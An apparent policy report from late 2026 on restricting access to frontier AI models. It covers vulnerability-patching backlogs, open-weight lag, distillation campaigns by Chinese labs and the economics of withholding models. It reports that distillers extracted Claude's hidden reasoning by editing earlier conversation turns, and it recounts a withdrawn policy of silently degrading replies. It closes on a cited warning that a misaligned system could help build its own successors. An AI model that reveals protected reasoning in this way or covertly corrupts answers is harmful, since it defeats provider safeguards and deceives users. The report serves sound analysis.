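Vetting works better for defenders who have time to apply. Individuals can now apply for Anthropic's Defense Access or OpenAI's Daybreak Blue, which weakens the objection that only large companies benefit. But a small firm that has just discovered an intruder cannot wait two days for a decision, and it may never have heard of either programme. Security researchers who write exploits have more difficulty getting access, because both companies allow that work only for approved organisations.

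Vetting can fail, as it did when Mythos leaked through a vendor. Imperfect vetting is still useful, because an attacker who has to steal or fake an identity needs more time and leaves more evidence. These obstacles deter ordinary criminals more than well-funded intelligence agencies, which might steal an account or use their own models.

### Finding flaws is faster than fixing them

A head start protects people only if defenders use it to fix flaws. The best public data concern open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic searches this software for flaws with Mythos Preview and other Claude models, reports them privately to the maintainers and publishes running totals. The May figures below come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), and the November figures come from Anthropic (2026). The last row is the number of reports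 minus the number of patches.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Open-source projects involved | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws with a known patch | 97 | 629 |
| Reported flaws without a known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Over these roughly five months, Anthropic reported about 650 flaws a month and maintainers patched about 100. The backlog roughly tripled. At that rate of patching, maintainers would need almost four years to clear it, even if Anthropic reported no new flaws.

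In May, Anthropic attributed the low number of patches partly to timing, since maintainers conventionally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public. Timing no longer explains the lack of patches for the older reports. Even if every patch up to November had fixed a flaw reported by 22 May, about 60% of those flaws would still have lacked a known fix. The estimate is rough because Anthropic sometimes misses patches that maintainers release without an announcement. Anthropic also removed many duplicate reports from the November totals, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026).

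The main shortage is of people. A serious flaw found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers have asked Anthropic to report more slowly. Checking the reports also takes time. By November the models had found 37,966 possible flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94% of those as real. Anthropic had sent another 3,225 reports to maintainers without this independent check.

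Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, questions how serious the flaws are. Garrity works for VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data. He compared the severity ratings that Claude and the maintainers gave the same findings. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, but the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%. If this pattern holds more widely, the backlog is less dangerous than it looks, and maintainers waste time on reports that Claude has marked as urgent.

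Garrity also found that Anthropic's public ledger listed 202 fixed flaws when its dashboard reported 421. Infrequent updates may explain some of the gap, but outsiders can't fully check the company's progress.

Organisations that own their code do much better. Mozilla made 271 fixes, and Anthropic reports that the latest release from Palo Alto Networks, a security company, contained more than five times as many patches as usual. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, including 400 of high or critical severity. The Glasswing partners had 10,000 or more serious flaws between them, but Anthropic did not say how many they had fixed in total, so the size of Glasswing's benefit remains uncertain.

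The most awkward comparison for supporters of restriction is with Opus 4.7, an ordinary model. Business customers used it to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in the first three weeks of Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning product. Anthropic explains that these customers were repairing their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. It does not say how serious the flaws were. Still, many companies could evidently improve their security without the most powerful model.

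Because repairs are the bottleneck, the value of wider access depends on who has to make them. A company with its own engineers can use a better model to make more repairs, so denying it access may leave flaws unfixed. But if a thousand more people had Mythos, an overloaded volunteer would mostly have more reports to read. Money and staff for maintainers would help more, and Anthropic has begun supporting a project that helps them sort incoming reports.

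### How long does the head start last?

In practice, the head start ends when attackers can get a similarly capable model without effective safeguards. This is easiest to measure for open-weight models. In July 2026, AISI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models in hacking by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

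AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, which tested skills such as finding software flaws and breaking encryption. GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well as Opus 4.6, released in February, which gives the four-month figure. On the longer cyber ranges, GLM-5.2 only matched Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier, in November. The ranges are closer to a complete attack, but AISI has few of them and considers this result weaker evidence. AISI also thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it did not tune its set-up for them.

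Other measurements are similar. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cyber capabilities at 6 to 7 months in October, when GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on its index. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in general ability between January and May 2026. That average covers much more than hacking, so the cyber figures are more relevant here.

Attackers who are several months behind are still dangerous. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks that leading models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that pace, a model 4 to 7 months behind could complete tasks about a third to just over half as long as those a leading model could. Lower costs may offset some of that disadvantage. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on one of AISI's ranges cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

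A made-up example shows why a few months can matter. Suppose defenders use a restricted model to find 1,000 flaws and fix 150 a month. If attackers get an equally capable model after four months, 400 flaws are still open, but after seven months none are. The table adds two less favourable cases.

| Illustrative case | Still open after 4 months | Still open after 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 150 fixed a month | 400 | 0 |
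| 100 fixed a month | 600 | 300 |
| 150 fixed a month, but defenders find 100 more each month | 800 | 650 |

Open-source software resembles the last case, except that its backlog is growing. Firefox is closer to the first, though new models can always find more flaws. Help Net Security reported in November that GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 Firefox flaws that earlier AI testing had missed.

The example counts every flaw equally, so it understates the benefit of fixing the worst ones first. Attackers also may not find the same flaws as defenders. On the other hand, a patch protects only the people who install it. The example also leaves out the repairs that excluded defenders could have made. If wider access raised the rate from 150 to 250 fixes a month, defenders would fix all 1,000 flaws in four months. That would favour wider access, provided it did not also give attackers the model much sooner.

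If open-weight models lag by 4 to 7 months, an equivalent of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April, would arrive between early August and early November 2026. AISI warned against assuming this, because Mythos Preview was an unusually large jump that open-weight developers might not match on schedule. UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) jointly assessed Kimi K3, released in July, and found it still significantly weaker than the newest leading models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

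Only defenders with access get the head start directly. A school outside the programmes benefits when its software suppliers fix their products and it installs the updates. If it relies on old software that nobody maintains, restricted access only delays when it faces better-equipped attackers. Which side will gain after that is hard to predict. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists 44 ways in which AI could affect attack and defence and finds no single answer.

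This evidence supports restricting access temporarily while defenders make repairs, then widening it as they finish. It gives much less support for restricting access indefinitely, because keeping defenders from using a closed model does little for security once attackers can download an equally capable one.

### Does the argument carry over to biology?

A software company can often fix a flaw within weeks and send the fix to users online. Defences against disease take far longer. The first Covid-19 vaccines took most of a year to get from the virus's genome to authorisation, which was exceptionally fast, and vaccinating people took longer. A lead of 4 to 7 months would therefore leave little time to develop new protection against an engineered virus.

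The case for restricting biological capabilities has to rest on the delay itself. An attack is less likely while a would-be attacker lacks the necessary help, even if nobody builds a new defence. But defences take years, so the delay would need to last for years too. One company cannot guarantee such a long delay if another developer publishes an open-weight model with the same capabilities.

It is also unclear how far open-weight models trail in biology. AISI states that its cyber results do not extend to other capabilities, and Epoch's average for general ability could hide large differences between subjects. When OpenAI assessed the risks of publishing its open-weight gpt-oss models, it trained versions to be as capable in biology as possible. These versions answered long written questions very well but fell far short of human experts at correcting faulty laboratory procedures. OpenAI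 also found that another open-weight model already performed at or near the same level, so it expected its release to add little risk.

Those results concern older models, but the difference between written knowledge and laboratory skill still matters. A hacker with a working exploit needs little more than a computer and a connection to the target, while someone with the design for a virus has to get materials, produce the virus and keep it viable. These extra steps give governments and companies other chances to intervene, such as by screening orders for synthetic DNA. They also make the benefit of restricting a model harder to estimate, because a better answer from the model may not enable a poorly trained attacker to complete the laboratory work.

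A biological attack could do more harm than a cyberattack, and the harm would be harder to reverse. A company can restore its computers from backups, but no one can recall a virus that is spreading between people. That could justify stricter filters in biology even with weaker evidence that they work. These filters hinder researchers whose work involves the same knowledge, such as those who design viral shells for gene therapy. Giving vetted researchers access can reduce this problem, but the resulting treatments may take years to reach patients and won't necessarily protect anyone against a biological attack.

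## Can restricting access stop rivals from copying a model?

A developer may restrict access to keep out competitors as well as attackers. Any rival that can send requests to a model can attempt distillation, which means training its own model on the answers. Restrictions make this slower and more expensive, and Anthropic reports a large fall in copying since it tightened its defences in 2026. But restrictions are unlikely to stop distillation while strong models are sold openly, because a rival can use false accounts or switch to another company's model.

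### How distillation works

In the original distillation method, which Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues described in 2015, a "student" model learns to match the probabilities that a "teacher" model assigns to its possible outputs. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains that an API does not reveal enough information for this, so rivals instead train on text that the teacher generates.

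Suppose a company wants its model to become better at repairing software. It would work roughly as follows:

1. The company writes thousands of prompts about broken programs, or takes them from its own customers' conversations.
2. It sends the prompts to the teacher and saves the answers. If it can, it also collects reasoning traces, the working that the teacher writes out before answering.
3. It removes wrong or badly written answers, often by asking the teacher to grade them.
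4. It trains the student to predict the saved text, which adjusts the student's weights.

Reasoning traces are the most valuable part of a teacher model's output for training a student model. A finished code fix shows the student which line to change, while the trace also shows which other causes the teacher considered and why it ruled them out.

A teacher can also help with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for good results. The teacher can write the tasks or grade the attempts.

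The student does not acquire the teacher's weights or its full range of abilities. Training on some teachers' answers makes a student worse, and researchers cannot always predict when. A student can also overtake its teacher. Interconnects describes a period when Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was ahead of the larger Claude Opus, largely because Anthropic had distilled Opus so well.

Nor does the student acquire the teacher's safeguards, so the rival has to build its own or go without.

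### When distillation breaks the rules

Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but providers' terms usually restrict distilling somebody else's model. OpenAI's agreement generally prohibits customers from using its outputs to develop competing models, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*.

Breaking those terms is not necessarily a crime. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation in The Straits Times, notes that distillation itself is legal, although US officials argue that some of it is intellectual property theft. Providers have also enforced their terms selectively. American academics used to worry that training on API outputs would get them into trouble, but Interconnects reports no known action against smaller developers.

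Anthropic uses the term "illicit distillation" for covert, industrial-scale copying without permission. The campaigns it describes often involve false identities, stolen credit cards and stolen API keys, which would be wrong whatever the customer did with the model's answers.

### The accusations and the evidence

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described further campaigns, bringing the number of accused companies to seven. The table gives the minimum number of exchanges that Anthropic attributed to each company.

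| Company | February report | September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No total |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not accused | 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | 400,000 in 20 days |
| SenseTime | Not accused | No total |

These totals overstate the amount of new training data. Zhipu used most of its exchanges over one ten-day period to clean up data it had already collected. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and passed off Claude's answers as their own models' answers. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in ten days and saved at least some of the exchanges for training.

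Anthropic says it identified the February culprits with high confidence from network addresses, details attached to requests and, in some cases, information from other companies. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. MiniMax's activity fitted its published product plans, and it redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. The methods are plausible, but Anthropic holds the underlying records.

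OpenAI has made similar accusations since early 2025, when it alleged that DeepSeek had extracted its models' reasoning. Wildeford notes in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models* that OpenAI and Google both published further claims in early 2026. Ruberry (2026) reports in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* that on 30 September OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation. OpenAI had found related activity across more than 15,000 users and linked a core group of them to Moonshot.

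Moonshot has previously denied developing its models through distillation. Alibaba did not respond when the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, asked about Anthropic's accusation in June. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) instead quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, who called the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Three months later, Anthropic accused SenseTime too. Chinese officials have told their US counterparts that distillation is a standard technique, but that they are open to acting where it amounts to theft.

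There is good independent evidence that the practice is common. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company records and government documents, and found researchers using American models to produce training data and companies building software to automate the process. US agencies including the National Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of model distillation in an advisory of 8 September, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). But IBTimes UK points out that nobody has independently published server logs, account records or training data that would prove the alleged campaigns took place, so Anthropic is still the only source for its exchange counts.

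### How much of rivals' progress does distillation explain?

The most useful evidence would be an experiment that trained the same student model on different amounts of a teacher model's output and measured how much it improved each time. Anthropic says its research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than the accused companies collected. It does not say how many exchanges it used, how large the gains were or which student models it trained, so outsiders cannot apply the result to a particular rival.

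After the February accusations, Interconnects roughly estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens between them, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. By comparison, Olmo 3, an American open model, was trained on 20 billion tokens at a similar stage. Interconnects concluded that that much data could meaningfully improve a model, but that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would make a negligible difference.

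The later campaigns were much larger. On the same assumption, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would contain about 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens. Interconnects' view that distillation was not crucial to Chinese models' abilities predates those figures, so it may understate the effect. But more data does not bring a proportional gain, especially if many exchanges cover the same skills.

A rival that uses distillation also still has to do much of the training itself. In large-scale reinforcement learning, the student model has to generate its own attempts at each task, which takes most of the computing power. Another model's answers cannot replace those attempts. Interconnects says Chinese laboratories have excellent systems for this kind of training, and regards distillation as partly a way to obtain more computing power when chips are scarce. Anthropic agrees that large-scale distillation requires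 advanced chips.

In 2023, Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, reportedly barred its researchers from distilling rivals' models and accepted that progress would be slower (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). This suggests that ByteDance expected distillation to help, but comparing the company with its competitors does not show how much it helps, because they differ in too many other ways.

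Distillation probably helps rivals catch up fastest in skills where one model has a clear lead, such as using software tools over many steps. Distillation alone cannot explain their progress, and no public evidence shows how many months it saves them. Stopping it completely might leave open-weight models further behind, but rivals with their own researchers and computers would keep improving.

### Which defences work, and who pays for them?

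Claude's API hides Claude's reasoning by encrypting it. The customer's software sends the encrypted reasoning back with the next message so that Claude can continue. Distillers found they could get Claude to print the hidden reasoning by editing the earlier conversation. One company tested more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique, and used the few that worked in a larger campaign.

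Anthropic now checks that the earlier conversation is unchanged, and on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 the check applies to every API account. Honest developers also edit conversations, for example to shorten them or add a tool, and the check may force them to rewrite their software. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, they can discard the affected reasoning instead, but this can significantly increase the output tokens they pay for. Researchers also lose access to reasoning like that once shown by Google's Gemini, which early research on reasoning models relied on.

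**Detecting suspicious use.** A single request for help with data analysis looks harmless, but it becomes suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations of it. Anthropic therefore looks for repeated prompts, shared payment methods and synchronised traffic. It has banned tens of thousands of accounts, often within two hours of a campaign starting.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) provides the strongest evidence for these defences. It reports early signs that new methods cut the data distillers collected by 90% to 99%. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* quotes Anthropic as saying that distillers extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens, which is the same reduction expressed as a ratio. Anthropic changed several defences together, so the figure does not show how much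 each contributed. Anthropic also cannot count copying that it fails to detect.

Anthropic puts the classifier's false-positive rate below 0.1%. If that rate applies to individual requests, the classifier could block up to 1,000 of every million legitimate ones. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that the company also bills persistent abusers for blocked requests. An honest customer mistaken for an abuser could therefore be charged for answers they never received.

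Anthropic does not sell Claude commercially in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, citing "legal, regulatory, and security risks" (The Hacker News, 2026). This regional ban gives Anthropic grounds to close an account without proving distillation, but the exchange counts show that large companies get around it easily. One network of unofficial resellers ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Most of the accounts that forwarded Moonshot's requests appeared to be in Singapore or Japan.

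The ban is more effective against customers who obey it, including those with no plans to build an AI model. For example, a Chinese-owned manufacturer's office in Germany cannot buy Claude to write its accounting software.

Anthropic has tightened verification for educational accounts, security researchers and start-ups, the routes fraudsters exploited most often. It may also ask a customer for identification after detecting signs of resale or use from an unsupported country. Targeted checks are less intrusive than checking everyone, but students and new companies are the least likely to have the required paperwork. A rival using an API key stolen from a genuine company may not look suspicious. Anthropic has not published a separate estimate of how much these checks help.

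Withholding the API is the most direct defence against distillation, but it also has the biggest drawback, because it shuts out every customer without approval. By September Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil its restricted models, Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. Withholding access still protects less than it appears to, because a rival could try to copy Mythos 5's general reasoning through its public version, Fable 5.

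A developer could compromise by selling only a chatbot or coding agent, which would give it more control over what customers could request. In *Cut Off*, Leicht expects many customers to end up with this kind of access. Rivals could still save the product's answers, though, and honest software companies could no longer build their own products on the model.

A developer could also secretly make its answers less useful to suspected copiers. Anthropic tried something similar in June because it was worried about AI systems improving themselves. It announced hidden interventions in some requests about AI development, which it expected to affect only about 0.03% of traffic, but customers could not tell whether they were affected. Willison (2026) objected to a model that silently corrupted its replies, and Anthropic withdrew the policy after researchers protested.

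When one company blocks copying, rivals can turn to another company's model. Zhipu abandoned an attempt to copy Fable's hacking skills because the safeguards made the results poor. It switched to another American company's leading model and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the answers. According to anonymous sources, DeepSeek and Moonshot turned to GPT-6 Astra after Anthropic tightened its defences. If the sources are right, a 90% fall in copying from Anthropic could leave the total amount of copying almost unchanged.

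### A commercial reason and a security reason

Developers spend heavily on research before they can sell a model. Leicht argues that they will struggle to recover that money if a rival can distil the model within about six months and sell something similar for less. Preventing distillation also costs them sales. Anthropic says it has turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic. On purely commercial grounds, it would accept that loss only if copying threatened larger sales later.

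The security concern is that a rival may copy a model's dangerous skills without its safeguards. Anthropic's main example is GLM-5.3, the open-weight model Zhipu was developing when the company targeted American models' hacking skills. A US government testing centre judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far, able to build complete exploits.

Distillation may also weaken US controls on chip exports, which aim to slow China's AI development by limiting its computing power. In July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against Chinese companies whose covert distillation amounted to theft. Anthropic supports the export controls and argues that Chinese progress doesn't prove they have failed, because that progress depends in significant part on copying. This argument suits both Anthropic's policy position and its business. Interconnects considers distillation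 far harder to restrict than chips and thinks chip controls would have more effect.

The security argument is strongest when a rival copies dangerous skills and releases them without protection. It is much weaker for a skill like writing sales emails, where the main harm is that the original developer loses customers. Anthropic argues that the two cases are harder to separate, because it found that copying general reasoning could improve a student model's abilities in hacking and biology even when the collected exchanges contained little about either. If other researchers could reproduce that result, it would justify stronger protection for general-purpose models as well, but Anthropic's September report does not include the measurements they would need to check it.

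## When does a laboratory profit from keeping its best model?

A developer may keep a model off the market to prevent copying, but also because it might earn more by using the model than by selling it. *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell*, a July 2026 article in the newsletter Big Technology, argues that the better choice depends on how far ahead the developer is.

A developer with a long lead should sell access to its best model, because customers can't get anything as good elsewhere and will pay a high price. If several developers have similarly good models, competition pushes that price down, and most of the profit goes to whoever builds the best products on top of the models or owns the computers that run them. A developer with a narrow lead will soon have to compete on products anyway, so it may do better to keep the model to itself and build products that rivals, working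 with older models, cannot match.

In July, Big Technology thought OpenAI and Anthropic had a narrow lead. It no longer expected one or two companies to dominate, because competition from Chinese open-weight developers, Google, Meta and SpaceX could put five to seven companies at the top. OpenAI and Anthropic were also moving into products, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and Claude Design, while many established software companies were struggling with their old products. If Anthropic kept its best model from an accounting-software company that builds on Claude, only Anthropic could use that model to make a better accounting assistant, whereas selling it would let both companies do so.

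One weakness in the argument is that when the lead is narrow, customers who can't buy the best model can soon get something similar from a rival, and may not come back. The laboratory also needs time to build and sell its own product, so a lead of a few months could end before the product earns much. Withholding the model makes most sense if a short lead is enough to win customers who then stay, perhaps because they have moved their records into the new product.

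### Working out the cost

A developer that cares only about profit should withhold a model if:

*extra product profit + value of the computing power freed > lost API profit + later profit lost with departing customers*

Suppose that selling the model through the API would earn $500 million a month in profit and that the developer has a four-month lead. Withholding the model for those four months costs $2 billion in API profit, so the developer must earn more than that from it in other ways. The table shows variations on this made-up case, in billions of dollars.

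| Illustrative case | Lost API profit | Later loss from departing customers | Value of computing power freed | Extra product profit needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API profit stops for four months | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | More than 2.0 |
| An older model keeps 60% of the API profit | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | More than 0.8 |
| API profit stops, but the freed computers earn $200 million a month | 2.0 | 0 | 0.8 | More than 1.2 |
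| API profit stops, and departing customers cost $50 million a month for two more years | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0 | More than 3.2 |

The second case is the most realistic, because a developer that withholds its best model can still sell a second-tier one and lose only the difference in profit. But serving the second-tier model still takes computing capacity, so this case may free little of it. If the API profit is already net of computing costs, the freed capacity should be valued only at what it can earn above those costs.

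Anthropic had revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026). About $16.9 billion of that came in the third quarter, or $5.6 billion a month. The $500 million in the example would be about 9% of that monthly revenue, a plausible profit for one model, though Anthropic does not publish profits by model.

The accounts also suggest that losing customers could be expensive. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) reports that Anthropic's five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue over those nine months. That is roughly $8.3 billion. Many large customers have no long-term contract, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026), so they could leave quickly if a rival offered a better model.

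Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) puts Anthropic's net revenue retention at about 900%, which means that a typical group of existing customers was spending around nine times as much as a year earlier. Growth like that can't last, but while it does, a laboratory that loses a customer loses much more revenue than that customer's current monthly bill.

Anthropic did well while it was withholding Mythos Preview. Its revenue rose from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $11.56 billion in the second, even though the public could not buy a Mythos-class model until 9 June. It also made an operating profit of $974 million, its first in the six quarters the filing covers. Anthropic might have earned more by selling Mythos Preview openly. Still, the quarter shows that a company can withhold its best model for two months without losing its market, provided its second-tier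 model is good enough.

### Is there enough computing power to serve everyone?

Microsoft can supply one more copy of a program at almost no cost, but an AI developer has to run its model each time a customer uses it, on chips that could be used for something else. Leicht calls access to a frontier model zero-sum because capacity that serves one customer cannot serve another at the same time. He points out that leading developers have repeatedly run short of computing capacity, and that Anthropic was looking for more even in data centres belonging to its rival xAI.

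Leicht doesn't expect greater efficiency to solve the problem. Efficiency gains may make today's best model cheap next year, but by then customers who need the best will want its successor. He observed that the cost of frontier capabilities had been rising for years.

Prices have since moved the other way. In September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, which beat the company's flagship, Fable 5.1, on several important tests and cost 60% less per token (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*). Opus 5.5 also used fewer tokens to finish a task. In November, Fable 5.2 was better than Fable 5.1 and 20% cheaper. Lower prices don't necessarily mean lower costs, since a company may accept a lower margin to win customers before a share sale. But a company that was desperately short of computers would be unlikely to cut prices and attract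 more work.

A shortage does not by itself justify withholding the model either. The developer could raise the price or limit how much each customer uses, as Anthropic planned to do with Fable 5 in June. It gains from withholding the model only if using the computers itself is worth more than customers would pay for them.

New data centres could also change the developer's incentives. Anthropic has nearly $900 billion in computing commitments, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). While that capacity is being built, scarcity is a reason to ration access. Once it is available, Anthropic will need enough revenue to pay for it, and selling access to its best models is an obvious way to raise that money.

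### When using a model is worth more than selling it

A million output tokens from Fable 5.2 cost $40 whether they contain routine emails or the design of a profitable drug. The customer keeps any value above the price. If a model could run a business or make valuable discoveries with little human help, its developer might prefer to do the work itself and keep all the profit.

This would also weaken Big Technology's claim that a long lead favours selling. Selling access at a high price is attractive while customers contribute skills that the developer lacks. If the model supplies most of those skills, a developer with a long lead could enter one industry after another, and no rival could offer the same service.

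For now, competing in most industries takes more than a capable model. A company that wants to sell a drug has to run trials, win regulatory approval and manufacture the product. A drug company already knows how to do this, whereas an AI developer would have to hire the staff or buy a drug company. The developer will often profit more by selling the model to the drug company, or by offering it in return for a share of the revenue.

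AI research is an exception, because the developer already has the expertise and can use the results in its next model. In its prospectus, Anthropic says it is increasingly using AI to speed up its own research and warns that capabilities may advance faster than safeguards as a result, according to Arizona Daily Star's *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026).

A developer can sell a model and use it for research at the same time, because both uses can run on the same weights. Research therefore gives the developer a commercial reason to withhold the model only if computing power is so scarce that serving customers slows its research, or if the model would also help rivals with theirs. The second reason becomes stronger as models get better at AI research. If a model doubled the speed of everyone's research, its developer would get no further ahead, but keeping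 the model private could widen the developer's lead every month. Selling the model also lets rivals train their own models on its outputs, a technique called distillation, which could shorten the lead.

### What the companies have done so far

Big Technology acknowledged that withholding their best models would probably destroy the companies' API revenue just as they were preparing to sell shares. It quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who rejected the idea and said of the technology, "I want to put that in everyone's hands."

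The companies' behaviour in November supports the chief executive's promise, which is weak evidence by itself. Anthropic put its new flagship, Fable 5.2, on general sale on 9 November, Google followed with Gemini 4 Carbon the next day, and OpenAI with GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Fable then overtook Carbon on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used comparison of models, as reported in PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. All three companies sold their best new models even though the lead was narrow and changed hands quickly, the conditions in which withholding might be profitable, according to Big Technology.

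Anthropic had a particular reason to keep selling. On 19 November it listed its shares on the Nasdaq stock exchange and raised $81.3 billion, more than any previous share offering, as CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports. In its prospectus, it told investors that customers who pay according to use would provide "the substantial majority of total revenue for the foreseeable future". This forecast suggests that Anthropic did not plan to stop selling its best models. It could still move away from the API, though, because it could also charge by use for its own products.

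OpenAI may list its shares as early as 2027, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). The article cites a Reuters source who said OpenAI had told investors that its growth accelerated after it launched GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also said that price cuts on its cheaper models had increased usage. Withholding a general model before the listing would deprive OpenAI of the growth it wants to show investors.

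The pressure to sell may ease later. A company that has raised enough money can afford to lose API revenue for a while, and investors might welcome the shift away from API sales if the company's own products earn more. November's launches show that open sales made commercial sense for those models at that time, but not what a company would do with a model that was far better at research.

### How to tell a commercial motive from a safety motive

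Profit and safety can both lead a company to restrict a model, so we can infer little about the motive from the restriction alone. Commercial pressure can also lead a company to widen access. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* reports that Anthropic loosened its safeguards in September after customers complained about refusals. Anthropic expected 85% fewer interventions on medical and biological questions. In the same week, OpenAI limited the hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra and warned customers that its safeguards might interrupt legitimate work.

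OpenAI gave a safety reason for its decision in *Path to Astra*, explaining that the model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's own safety framework, which requires stronger safeguards. A rule written in advance makes it harder to invent a reason later. But OpenAI both writes the rule and judges whether a model has reached the level, so outsiders need to look at what the company does next.

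| What to look at | If profit is the main reason | If safety is the main reason | Evidence by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which abilities the company withholds | Those that would most improve its own products, such as coding | Those that could cause serious harm | The companies restrict help with hacking and biology, and sell their best coding models |
| Who gets approval | Customers that do not compete with the company | Any customer that can use the model securely | Anthropic sells its own security scanner but also supplies Mythos to other security companies |
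| How the company uses the model itself | It uses the model freely and builds products on it | It also limits internal use if it fears losing control | OpenAI has paused some internal training |
| When the restriction ends | When a rival catches up | When safeguards or defences improve | Unclear for Mythos Preview |

The last test is hard to apply because safety and commercial motives can predict the same decision. By the time Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, it had filters for the public version, as a safety motive would predict. But OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was already on sale and had matched Mythos Preview on several hacking tests, so a commercial motive would also have predicted a release. If an open-weight model catches up, both motives again predict looser restrictions.

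A more useful case would be a rival launching an equally capable closed model with safeguards that work. Attackers would gain little from the launch, so it would give a company new reason to release its own model only if the company was worried about sales, not misuse. If a company then dropped its restrictions within days without improving its safeguards, that would be good evidence of a commercial motive.

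A company's own products can also suggest whether it restricts a model for safety or for profit. Claude Security brings Anthropic revenue but also limits what an attacker can do with Mythos. If Anthropic refused to let other companies build equally secure products on Mythos, safety would not explain the refusal, but so far it has worked with some of them. OpenAI's plan to cut off the coding company Cursor after SpaceX bought it looks more commercially motivated, although a company may also worry about a rival copying its model.

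OpenAI's pauses are better evidence of a safety motive, because they slow its own research as well as its sales. A company that kept a model purely for profit would want to use it as much as possible. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that OpenAI, in a document published on 18 November, described pauses in internal training and a decision to postpone GPT-6.1 Astra until it met the company's safety criteria. However, OpenAI could sell other models in the meantime, and an accident before a share sale would cost it a great deal, so caution may also have served its financial interests.

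### Could internal use concentrate power?

A company that keeps its best models for itself denies outsiders a useful product and may also put them at risk. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, is based on the expectation that the most advanced systems will be used first inside the companies that build them. It considers why companies might reduce outside access and warns of two dangers. A misaligned system, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, could help build its own successors, and a company could gain a great deal of power without anyone outside noticing.

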